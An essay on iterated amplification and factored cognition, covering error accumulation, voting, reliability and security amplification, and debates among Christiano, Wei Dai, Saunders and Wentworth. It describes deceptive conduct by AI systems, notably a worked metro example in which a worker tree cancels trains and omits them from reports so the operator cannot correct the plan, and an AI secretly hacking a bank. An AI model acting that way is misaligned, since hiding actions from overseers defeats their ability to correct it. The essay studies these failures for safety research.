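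The same participant also argued that if the workers behave like functions in a computer program, their intentions hardly matter as long as they do what they are told. All the difficulty of alignment would then lie in the method for combining their answers, and designing a safe method may be as hard as aligning an AI in any other way.

Christiano's treatment of creativity illustrates the problem. Where a person would have a flash of insight, a tree can generate an enormous number of candidate solutions and test each one. A search this powerful may find a candidate that exploits a weakness in the tests. Christiano recognised that splitting up the work replaces the problem of finding a good solution with the problem of judging solutions securely. He hopes that judging is easier, because workers could divide it into smaller tasks that need only smaller searches. If they can't, replacing one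 person's insight with a search has introduced the kind of optimization he set out to exclude.

Christiano hoped experiments could settle the disagreement. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he proposed looking for simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions.

### Two innocent questions

Christiano himself gave an example in which every worker behaves sensibly and the group still goes wrong. One worker answers the question "What does the user want?" with a description of the user's values. Another answers "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions sound harmless, but together they can produce a system that is not *corrigible*. A corrigible system is honest and cooperative towards the people it serves, including when they want to correct it.

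Suppose the metro operator asks a tree of workers how to run the line next winter. The first worker reports, accurately enough, that the operator wants few late trains. Others score each possible plan by how well it fits this description, and a worker near the top picks the plan with the highest score. The numbers below are invented. If the operator notices a plan she dislikes, she replaces it with ordinary repairs, which score 70.

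| Plan | Score if it stays in force | Chance that she reverses it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the oldest signals | 70 | 0% | 70 |
| Cancel trains that are running late, and tell her | 90 | 80% | 74 |
| Cancel trains that are running late, and omit this from the weekly report | 90 | 10% | 88 |

The workers wrote down an incomplete account of the operator's wishes and then searched for the plan that best satisfied it. Cancelling trains satisfied it well because cancelled trains are never late, although the operator would have been appalled. Hiding the cancellations from her satisfied it even better, because she couldn't reverse what she didn't know about. The workers therefore arrived at a plan that kept her uninformed, even though none of them wanted to deceive her.

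Christiano discussed the example with readers in the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), an essay by Wei Dai, a computer engineer and one of the scheme's most persistent critics. One reader made the general point using V for the user's real values and V\* for the system's approximation of them. If the system reveals that it is maximising V\*, the user will try to correct it, which lowers the score on V\*. A system that models the user well will therefore tend to hide what it is doing.

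The reader wondered whether the danger would disappear if the system had a good enough picture of the user's values, or if it optimised only mildly. Christiano thought not. He considered "What behaviour is best according to those values?" the wrong question and would replace it with something like "Given our best guess about what the user values, what should I do?" Unlike a worker looking for the plan that scores best on a fixed description, a worker answering the second question has to remember that V\* is only a guess about somebody else's wishes, and so has a reason to consult the operator before cancelling her trains.

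Christiano applied the same idea to making toast. Workers should ask for a method together with its advantages and drawbacks, and work out both at the same time, rather than ask only for the fastest method. A worker who reasons backwards from a goal and arrives at "make sure nobody can stop me" should recognise that something has gone wrong. Christiano thought it looked feasible to do all of a system's optimization this way, but he wasn't certain. It would probably take a larger tree to reach the same performance.

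A harmful action can come from incompetence rather than incorrigibility. Wei Dai asked about an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks a bank, without knowing that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence, but said the AI would be incorrigible if it kept the hack secret *because* it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He hoped that a merely incompetent system would stay open to correction and so improve over time.

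The discussion also showed that the dangerous question is easy to miss. Wei Dai had misunderstood the example, assuming that any description of the user's values would include the uncertainty about them, and he guessed that more than 80% of readers had misunderstood it too. If people who study the scheme closely can disagree about what is wrong with a question, a worker with 15 minutes may well pass it along. Christiano thought that good sense would not be enough and that workers would need to know which kinds of optimization cause trouble. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might already be able to avoid them, but he was counting on further theoretical progress.

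### How much each worker should see

If workers need to recognise dangerous questions, somebody has to teach them. The researcher William Saunders argued in 2019 that people often leave this training out when they picture HCH. They imagine someone called Bob taking short jobs on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Bob is decent and thinks like a human being, so it seems natural that a tree of Bobs would reason humanely. Saunders thought that Bob's decency might help but did not by itself show that the tree would be safe, because a large enough tree might still hand control to an unsafe process, on purpose or by accident.

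He described two stronger versions. In one, a team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million questions that they believe cover all human reasoning. For each question, they specify the subquestions to ask and a rule for combining the answers, so the "human" in the tree is a lookup table. In the other, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions safely, which Bob studies and applies. Bob is needed mainly because the full table would be too big to write out. In both cases, the argument for safety depends on the team's preparation and testing.

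In Searle's terms, Saunders has moved the trust from the person in the room to the people who wrote the rulebook. This partly answers Yudkowsky's premise, since they may understand what the rules do even if Bob doesn't. But they may not foresee what the rules will do when a tree applies them a million times. Wei Dai asked whether the scheme now depended on researchers solving every important problem of reasoning in advance, which many people had hoped it would avoid. Saunders agreed that it did to some extent, but thought a table could still include safeguards that a short formal theory would lack, such as extra entries for misspelled questions and a thousand questions that check whether something has gone wrong.

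Saunders had earlier distinguished two kinds of oversight by how much each worker takes in. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person has between 15 minutes and a day, can read as much as time allows, and handles requests in ordinary language. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, a worker can respond only to inputs from a fixed, finite set. Workers pass anything larger through the tree as pointers, without opening them.

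Christiano's reason for considering such narrow workers was security. A longer message leaves more room for an argument or a threat that turns a worker against the group, and a corrupted worker could pass the same message to others. He guessed that a set of about 10⁸ inputs would probably contain no such message, while a set of 10³⁰ probably would. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are

10,000² = 10⁸

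possible two-word phrases, while 10³⁰ corresponds to phrases of between seven and eight words. Ordinary English is much more predictable than words picked at random, so Saunders estimated that the smaller set would cover about ten words of typical text. At 30 seconds per input, 420 people working full time could inspect all 10⁸ in about a year. No number of people could inspect 10³⁰.

But a worker who sees so little can't apply much judgment. A high-bandwidth worker reviewing the metro plan might read the whole chapter on the weekend's electrical work and realise that it cuts power to the tunnel ventilation. A low-bandwidth worker might see only "Is 22:00 before 02:00?" This worker is very hard to corrupt, but also can't notice that the passengers could suffocate. The tree can still catch the problem if its rules lead somebody to ask about ventilation, but that depends on the rules rather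 than the worker's judgment. A lookup table could replace every low-bandwidth worker, so anyone who doubts that repeated use of a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

Saunders warned against mixing the evidence for the two designs. High-bandwidth oversight is easier to imagine working, because its workers are recognisably people thinking about a problem. Christiano's confidence, however, was mostly in low-bandwidth oversight. Someone who finds high-bandwidth oversight plausible and takes Christiano's optimism as further support is treating arguments for two different schemes as if they supported each other.

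Low-bandwidth work may achieve more than it first seems to. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about a picture that the judge can't see. One debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that the left ear is bounded by two lines meeting at about 60 degrees, and so on until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought that the honest debater could win quite easily, and that an amplified system could therefore classify images without any worker seeing one. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, and the final dispute in this game has a clear answer, unlike a question about how much risk is acceptable.

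### Skills that nobody can take apart

Wei Dai raised a different kind of case, in which people have a skill they can't explain. A fluent translator has absorbed thousands of French sentences and their English equivalents. This skill is stored somewhere in the connections of the translator's brain, and the translator can use it only by reading a French sentence. If a tree gives each worker a word or two, nobody reads a whole sentence, so the skill is never used, even if every worker is an excellent translator.

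Christiano accepted this and proposed to keep splitting tasks anyway. The drawback is an *impoverished overseer*, who can respond only to something like the billion most common queries. After enough rounds, such an overseer might know no French and be able to suggest only that someone consult a dictionary. Christiano thought this could be acceptable if a large enough group of impoverished overseers could still learn whatever it needed from outside sources, including human translators. The important question for him was whether the group could become arbitrarily capable this way.

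When Wei Dai asked how the translation would work, Christiano sketched the beginning of a tree of questions. The test was a subtly ambiguous 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. A worker would consider every way of cutting the sentence in two, ask others for the plausible meanings of each half, and then ask which pairs of meanings fit together. Workers would cut each half again in the same way. There are about 1.8 billion ways to cut a 20-word sentence down to single words, but the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so a tree that stored its answers would need far fewer calls. Christiano expected this tree to find the obvious meaning. It would have to go much deeper to find the less obvious one, and he wasn't sure it could succeed without searching a very large database of how people use such phrases.

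Wei Dai extends the point from translation to helpfulness. When he tries to be helpful, he builds a picture of the other person, uses it to interpret the request, and looks for an action that respects the person's wishes and leaves them in control. He can't fully explain how he does this. If helpfulness is a skill like translation, then splitting tasks very finely may discard the good intentions that the induction was supposed to preserve. The result would be an overseer that takes requests too literally and doesn't notice when they are ambiguous.

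An overseer could perhaps learn helpfulness from outside, as Christiano had suggested for French, but Wei Dai pointed out that this would bring back the original trade-off. In long, rich exchanges, the overseer may corrupt the people it learns from and pick up a corrupted idea of helpfulness, but tiny exchanges won't give it the information it needs.

He later added a note that he had used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano. Christiano didn't require a corrigible system to understand people as well as a person does, as long as it helped as best it could and did nothing to prevent correction. Christiano called the essay a reasonable but not decisive objection. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that avoids incorrigible optimization from the start and gets better at understanding people as it grows. The disagreement is then about whether refraining from harmful optimization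 takes less tacit knowledge than being helpful. The example of the cancelled trains suggests that refraining takes a fair amount, because a worker has to sense that a question about what is "best" is leading toward harm.

### The missing assumption

By the end of this discussion, both sides accepted that aligned parts alone don't guarantee an aligned whole. Wei Dai suggested that the scheme needs "alignment+X", for an X that nobody had yet identified. Christiano agreed that one could either strengthen the property that the induction preserves or change how amplification combines the workers.

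The requirement on such a property, P, is easy to write down in the notation for iterated amplification:

- A[0] has P.
- If A[t] has P, then so does Amplify(H, A[t]).
- If an amplified system has P, then so does the model distilled from it.
- Any system with P is trying to help the people it serves.

"Trying to help" meets the last condition automatically but fails the second, as the Turing machine and the cancelled trains show. Yudkowsky's premise suggests a stronger P, that workers understand everything important the group does well enough to stop it. This would make composition much safer, but it would probably also limit the group to problems its members can understand, and the purpose of amplification is to solve problems they can't.

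Christiano's approach suggests a narrower assumption, that the workers are trying to help and that no question they ask or search they start favours outcomes people would reject or be unable to correct. If this held at every round, a group could do things none of its members understood without turning against the people it served. This is the most promising candidate to come out of the exchange, but in 2018 it was still only a hope. Christiano said he had no simple definition of corrigibility, only intuitions that a precise one might exist. He also warned that his list of ways a group could become incorrigible might be incomplete without a clearer account of optimization.

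Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before taking a practical interest in the scheme. Imperfect imitations of good people would have to remain good, and combining them would have to produce a highly capable system still governed by the goodness of its parts. Imperfect imitations of that system would have to keep this property. He also wanted a way to get faithful imitations without already having a powerful AI that people could trust. He specified what a proof would have to establish, but not what would make these conditions true.

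A usable version of the assumption must be one that workers can follow with the information they have. This is hard because the same question can be harmless in one part of a tree and dangerous in another. "Which of these plans would the operator be least likely to notice?" is a good question for workers checking for concealment, but a dangerous one for workers choosing a plan. A worker who sees only the question can't tell which group it came from.

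## How errors accumulate, repeat and spread inside divided reasoning

Even if every worker in a tree is trying to help and none starts a dangerous search, they will still make mistakes. Many of these will be harmless, and other workers may catch some of the rest. But in a large tree even rare mistakes add up, and workers who see little of the problem may be unable to notice them. Copies of one worker may all make the same mistake, and workers may pass a wrong answer that sounds convincing all the way to the top.

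### Small error rates in large trees

Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right. Each worker gets a step right 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 1,000 steps are right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Workers who make one mistake in a thousand therefore reach a wrong conclusion nearly two-thirds of the time. In the tree of 1,111,111 nodes, they would make about 1,111 mistakes, and the chance of making none is practically zero.

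This is a worst case, because few real conclusions depend on every step. If a worker reports that three maintenance vehicles will run during the metro works when the plan says two, the verdict stays the same. A worker higher up may also notice that an answer makes no sense. Nobody knows what fraction of the steps in a realistic tree would be necessary, but even if it were only one in a thousand, the large tree would still have about 1,111 necessary steps.

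Engineers have long dealt with unreliable parts by repeating the work. If three workers answer each question separately and the majority answer wins, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong. The chance of this is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

Over 1,000 steps, the chance of failure falls from 63% to about 0.3%. A larger tree needs more copies, but not many more.

| Workers answering each question | Chance of failure, 1,000 necessary steps | Chance of failure, 1,111,111 necessary steps |
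|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with language models on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models that tried to write out a whole solution usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost never with more.

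Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call for each move. The model saw a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the new positions. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the chance that a single call gives the right answer. If all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the hardest case for voting, the right answer wins with probability

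1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 99% and a lead of three votes, a step goes wrong about once in a million times, which gives only a 34% chance of getting through the whole puzzle without an error. A lead of four votes raises the chance to about 99%. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step.

The method depends on very small steps. If each call had to produce a long run of moves, two calls would rarely agree on all of them, and the researchers calculate that the cost would rise exponentially with the run's length.

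The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model, and required an answer to lead by three votes before it was accepted. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. This is strong evidence that error accumulation alone doesn't make large trees of calls unreliable.

The puzzle is close to a best case. Every call received a correct strategy, so nobody had to work out how to split the problem. Each step had one right answer that the researchers could compute in advance, which let them measure the model's error rate before paying for a million steps. They distinguish *execution* (following a plan) from *insight* (coming up with one), and leave insight mostly to future work. In a preliminary version, the models also voted on how to split up the multiplication of large numbers. The results were promising, but multiplication has checkable answers too. An overseer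 judging the metro plan, by contrast, has to think of asking about the radio and then decide whether an untested radio justifies delaying the works.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano proposed something similar for amplified overseers in 2016 and called it *reliability amplification*. He worried more about workers who occasionally turn against the people they serve than about calculation errors. In his simplified model, each worker is hostile with probability ε and otherwise helpful. If ten workers contribute to a decision and any hostile one can ruin it, the risk rises to nearly 10ε. Amplification therefore makes a system more capable but less reliable, and even a tiny initial risk could become a near certainty after a few rounds.

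To bring the risk back down, Christiano would draw three workers at random. They talk, each proposes an action, and each then votes for all the proposals they approve of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. The probability that two or more workers are hostile is only about 3ε². The probability that exactly one is hostile is about 3ε, and picking a proposal at random would then choose the hostile worker's proposal a third of the time. That brings the risk back to about ε, so the scheme doesn't reduce the risk unless the two helpful workers can recognise a good proposal better than chance.

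Suppose they always can. Each round of amplification then multiplies the risk by about ten, and voting changes the result to roughly three times its square. If the risk starts at 0.1%, amplification raises it to 1% and voting lowers it to 0.03%. After the next round it is about 0.003%. But if it starts at 1%, amplification raises it to 10% and voting lowers it only to 2.8%, and after the next round it is about 19%. With these numbers, the risk falls with every round if it starts below about a third of a percent, and rises if it starts above that.

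Helpful workers who are often fooled would do worse. If each vote only halved the risk, it would take more than three votes to offset the risk added by one round of amplification. Voting also reduces capability, because workers who argue about one another's proposals have less time to think about their own. Christiano's approach requires amplification to add more capability than voting takes away, which he considered plausible but far from certain.

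He also listed ways this is harder than repeating a calculation. A calculation has one right answer, while a question about what to do may have many acceptable ones. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each worker picks one of the 100 at random. Unless the workers can agree on which answers are good, voting can't reduce the risk of a bad answer below 1%.

The workers also need similar abilities. A hostile worker who is much cleverer than the others could talk them into a bad proposal, or influence their choice between two honest ones without their noticing. And if a decision is the first of many, the worker who proposed it may have a plan that nobody else understands. The group would then depend on that worker for every later step, so Christiano wants the plan written down in a form that any of them could continue.

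An overseer that gives rewards in training already has some protection against random lapses. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the overseer fails 1% of the time, the failures shift the average reward for an action by at most 0.01, so training still discourages terrible actions. But if the failures always involve the same actions, training will push the system towards those actions.

### What a worker doesn't see

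A vote also helps little when none of the workers has been shown enough information. For example, page 14 of the metro plan might put the time for restoring the old signals at four hours, while page 61 mentions that the depot with the spare parts closes on Saturday night. Ten workers who read only page 14 will all answer "four hours". They have read the page correctly, but the overseer still gets the wrong answer because none of them saw page 61.

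Ought (2020) ran into this problem in an experiment. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that counted against the claim. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. The argument passed only if every step passed.

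The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgments. Judges did no better than chance when they saw only a claim, but did better when they also saw an argument for it. With the larger arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims.

These figures overstate how well the method worked. After seeing the data, Ought chose cut-offs for accepting a step that would keep false acceptances low. With two other reasonable choices, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the results don't establish that the larger arguments worked better than the smaller ones.

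The weakest-link rule also makes an overseer more likely to reject sound arguments as they get longer. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, a sound argument of four steps passes 66% of the time, but one of 50 steps passes only 0.5%.

Ought's examples of wrong acceptances show how context gets lost. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A judge who saw only these words could reasonably conclude that the characters were teenagers. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, and one of them had a college degree, but the evidence was scattered through the review. Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole text, then

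P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The opposing expert could use quotations of only about 200 characters from a review that might run to 5,000. Sometimes a slightly longer quotation would have corrected the impression, but in other cases no single passage would have been enough.

Judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. None of them showed that the reviewer was excited about the politics, and in fact the film's artistic treatment of history had impressed him. The second expert had no way to point this out, because a quotation can't show that other evidence is missing. With one setting of the cut-offs, the method accepted nine false claims,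 and judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

True claims were also misjudged, because a review may show that a film is good by describing scene after scene, without a single sentence of praise. Ought expected larger trees and rebuttals in the experts' own words to reduce both kinds of error, but hadn't tried either.

The film reviews were a harder test than the Towers of Hanoi, because nobody could compute whether a quotation supported a claim. But the judges had help from experts who had read the whole text, divided up each argument and decided which claims counted as true. The workers in an amplified overseer would have to work out the division themselves, often on questions no expert could answer.

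Teams of language models have since provided many more examples. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues drew up MAST, a widely used classification of these teams' failures. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of such teams, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) explains the three broad groups. "System design issues" include agents that ignore their instructions and tasks with no clear stopping point. "Inter-agent misalignment" means breakdowns in coordination, such as drifting off the task or ignoring what another agent has said. "Task verification" covers missing or mistaken checks of the results.

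*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an analysis of a little over 200 records, design issues made up about 42% of the failures, coordination 37% and verification 21%. The proportions depend heavily on the system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same classification to a system that uses language models to carry out investigations. The system's agents rarely withheld information (0.8%) or ignored one another's input (1.9%). They much more often approved a wrong result (9.1%) or pressed on when the task was ambiguous instead of asking (6.8%).

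The teams in the original classification shared a workspace, so their members could see more of one another's work than the nodes of a factored tree can. A later classification, in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), covers agents that each keep a private context, which is closer to the tree. Some failures disappear, such as losing the history of a shared conversation, because these agents don't have one. Others get worse, including failure to ask for clarification and failure to keep to the task as specified. An agent may also never discover that another agent has an ability it needs.

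*The Ineliminable Anchor* notes from accident research that controllers can interact badly even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. This supports the fourth premise of the opaque overseer objection, that checking individual steps doesn't settle whether the whole is sound. The film reviews support it more directly, because each judge could make a sensible estimate from the words on the screen and the method could still accept a false claim.

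### Mistakes that every copy makes

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites Cemri and colleagues' work as evidence that better individual models won't be enough, and proposes redundancy and consensus instead. But consensus helps only if the agents make different mistakes.

Take the 1,000 necessary steps again, with three workers answering each question. Each worker is still wrong once in a thousand times, but now one-tenth of the errors are shared, so that whenever one of these occurs all three workers make it. A shared error then occurs on one step in 10,000, and the vote can't correct it. The chance of at least one shared error is

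1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The errors that remain independent add about 0.2%, bringing the total close to 10%, compared with 0.3% when all errors were independent. Using 100 copies instead of three would lower the total only to 9.5%. In the tree of 1,111,111 nodes, about 111 shared errors would get through no matter how many copies voted.

Voting makes errors more likely on questions that most workers get wrong. If each of three workers has a 60% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time, and if each has a 90% chance, the majority is wrong about 97% of the time. Christiano acknowledged this limit. Reliability amplification can correct a worker's random errors, but not errors caused by a clever argument that would turn every copy of the same person against the group.

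The million-step experiment had a mild version of the problem. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice. No step came out wrong both times, so the errors looked independent. If they had been, the first two votes in the full run would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. Both were wrong on many more steps than that when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. One step took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The researchers found no obvious reason why a few steps were so much harder for the model than others that looked just like them.

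A pilot test can easily miss errors this rare. If ten steps in a million reliably confuse the model, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing even one of them.

The system dealt with the problem by discarding long and badly formatted answers, which removed many of the double errors. The error rate was around one in a thousand for short answers but about one in ten for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens, because the model tended to repeat itself without making progress once it was confused. This filter works when confusion shows in an answer's length or format, but it wouldn't remove a mistake that a model consistently makes in short, fluent answers.

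Using different models is the obvious alternative. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much difference it would make. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers built on an older measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

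Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 94%, κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, and both are wrong on 7% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

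One study compared the mistakes of 130 language models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. It grouped the models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models given extra training to follow instructions. An overseer built from several companies' best models may therefore be less diverse than it looks.

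Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked written answers from a range of other models without seeing the correct answers. The more similar a model was to its judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, because similar models also tended to be accurate. But after the researchers allowed for accuracy, a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained for every judge. For example, a judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

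This is a particular problem for iterated amplification, because copies of a model help produce the answers that the same model then trains on, making judge and student about as similar as they could be. In a separate experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that a strong model gained more from a weak model's labels when the two made different mistakes. The findings are correlations from multiple-choice tests, where the answers are known and the questions don't have to be divided up, and the models are now well behind the best available. Still, they give a reason to doubt the independence that every calculation about voting depends on.

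### Messages that persuade their way to the top

The workers' mistakes so far have affected only the next calculation. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a kind of mistake that spreads.

A worker near the bottom of an HCH tree might ignore the question and send back a claim that the person at the top urgently needs to know some fact X, with an argument. If the workers above find it convincing, they pass it on. In a huge tree, many workers will produce such messages, and anyone who receives several must choose which to forward. The messages that reach the top are the ones people are most inclined to forward, whether or not they are true. Wentworth calls this *memetic* selection, after the idea that beliefs and slogans compete for attention much as genes compete to be passed on.

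Some invented numbers show how strong the selection could be. Suppose that 100 of the million workers on the bottom level of the large tree send such a message, and that five workers stand between each of them and the person at the top. Each worker has a 10% chance of forwarding an ordinary one, so it reaches the top once in 100,000 times. But one of the 100 messages is so gripping that each worker has a 90% chance of forwarding it, so it reaches the top 59% of the time. If an urgent message reaches the person at the top, it's almost certainly that one.

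The calculation doesn't depend on whether the message is true, and every worker who forwards it may sincerely believe they are helping. Asking more copies at each level wouldn't help much, since an argument that convinces one copy will probably convince the others. True messages may be more convincing on average. Memetic selection is dangerous mainly on questions where workers can't tell a sound argument from an impressive one, and a tree with a million workers has many chances to produce an impressive one.

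Small teams of language models already let wrong answers prevail over better ones, though in simpler ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents had to settle on a probability. In one, the group dropped a correct minority view after other agents criticized it. In another, the later agents in a chain gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any evidence. In the third, the agents moved towards a midpoint between their views. Three single cases can't show how often this happens, and nobody has yet run a tree large enough to test Wentworth's example.

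One participant in the discussion suggested letting the workers run experiments. A false message that the radio works in the tunnels wouldn't spread far if any worker could go and test the radio there. Wentworth's concern is therefore greatest for questions that no experiment can answer in time.

### Whether human institutions are a fair guide

Wentworth's pessimism about HCH came partly from watching organisations struggle to divide up work. Wei Dai objected that most of what goes wrong in organisations may not apply to HCH. Economic theories of why firms and markets are inefficient nearly always assume that people want different things, as when employees take credit for other people's work or departments fight over budgets. Copies of one person would share the same goals, and an ideal tree would have unlimited free labour for coordinating them.

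Wentworth drew a different lesson from the same theories. He thinks much of the difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out which person or decision was responsible for a good or bad result. Conflicting interests make this harder because people distort the evidence, but it would be hard even if everyone agreed about everything. Prices, for example, give people an incentive to economise, but people can also learn from them how much others need something, which would be useful even if no one were selfish.

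Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they replaced the rules with a charge, paid to the house, of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The housemates trusted each other to report honestly, but the charge still ended most of the arguments because each person could see from it how much a risk affected the others.

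Wei Dai accepted that people with shared goals still need information, but he pointed out that collecting it is just more work, and an ideal tree has unlimited workers. He asked why alignment and unlimited labour together would still not be enough. Wentworth replied that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly weren't competing for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that people tend to play down evidence against their own answers without meaning to, and that copies of a person would share that habit.

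This is only a partial answer. The startups didn't have free labour, so they can't show what it would achieve, and Wentworth himself thought that a small team of copies of him would do far better than he could alone. His argument is stronger on the narrower question of whether shared goals are enough to remove the difficulty of credit assignment. Teams of language models don't compete for salaries or promotions, yet finding out which agent caused a failure has become a research subject of its own. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) surveys the methods. To train a model to locate faults, one group replayed records of failed runs with changes and planted errors in others. Most of these methods use a record of what the agents did but don't explicitly use information about who was communicating with whom.

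People also disagree about whether institutions show that problems can be split up. Large companies do things that no individual could, which looks like good evidence for factored cognition. Wentworth agreed that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work successfully. But he noted that a company of 100 people can give a hard problem to one talented employee for a month, and a tree of workers who each have 15 minutes can't. Divided reasoning also has to work on every necessary part of a problem, so a single part that nobody can split without losing something important may spoil the result.

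### Making the group harder to fool than its members

Christiano's response to dangerous messages is *security amplification*. He defines an *attack* as a series of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating, whether it is a deliberate trick or an argument that happens to have that effect. Security amplification tries to combine workers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Workers split large questions into simpler ones, and no single worker reads anything complicated enough to contain an attack.

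This requires a measure of how complicated a question is. Christiano imagines asking a well-meaning person to pick questions at random, by whatever mixture of methods they like, and writes µ(Q) for the chance that they pick question Q. The complexity of the question is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits, using logarithms to base 2, so a question that turns up once in about a thousand tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that turns up once in about a million has 20. An attack on a careful person should be very unlikely to turn up by chance, so its complexity should be high. The hope is that workers can break every question down into basic questions that are less complex than the simplest attack.

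Splitting a question doesn't automatically make it simpler in this sense. Christiano assumes that half the time the person picks a question by first thinking of a larger one and then taking one of its subquestions. Suppose a subquestion Q′ could come from several larger questions, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, each of which has N subquestions. Then

µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Q′ is therefore simpler than the question it came from as long as that question accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of the total in brackets. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32. A worker who reads Q′ must then be as unsure of the original question as if there were at least 32 equally likely candidates, so splitting has to discard about five bits of information. "When did this happen?" easily meets this condition, because people could ask it while investigating the causes of the Great Depression, the consequences of the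 Spanish flu or thousands of other topics.

Christiano guessed that 10⁸ questions are probably safe and 10³⁰ are not, which on this scale puts the simplest attack between about 27 and 100 bits. People could test the lower end of that range. He suspected that a deliberate search would find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as picking questions at random. If developers found one, they could train the overseer to resist it.

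The gap between the two numbers is enormous, but a growing tree would cross it fairly quickly. With ten subquestions per node, the bottom level has 10⁸ questions at a depth of eight levels and 10³⁰ at a depth of 30, and each round of iterated amplification adds about one level. If every question were a fresh random draw, the tree would soon leave the range that Christiano considered safe. His scheme therefore depends on questions recurring. If splitting does make questions simpler, the workers at the bottom will repeatedly see the same limited set of basic questions, and people can check that set in advance.

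Christiano was sure his definition of complexity wasn't the right one, and he still needed an argument that workers can always split a complicated question into strictly simpler ones. He thought security and reliability amplification could probably also deal with persuasive messages spreading through a group, since both work on groups as well as individuals, but he said the tools for analysing this were missing.

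By this measure, a question is safest when the worker can infer least about its purpose, but that lack of context also keeps low-bandwidth workers from noticing problems. "Has anyone tested the radio in the tunnels?" reveals a good deal about the question above it, so it may be hardly any simpler than that question. "What is 22:00 plus four hours?" could serve almost any purpose, so a worker who gets it has no reason to mention that the depot will be closed.

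## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate is one way to deal with mistakes in a tree that is too large to read. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One lays out the tree and the other tries to find a mistake in it, so the judge has to check only the part that the second debater disputes.

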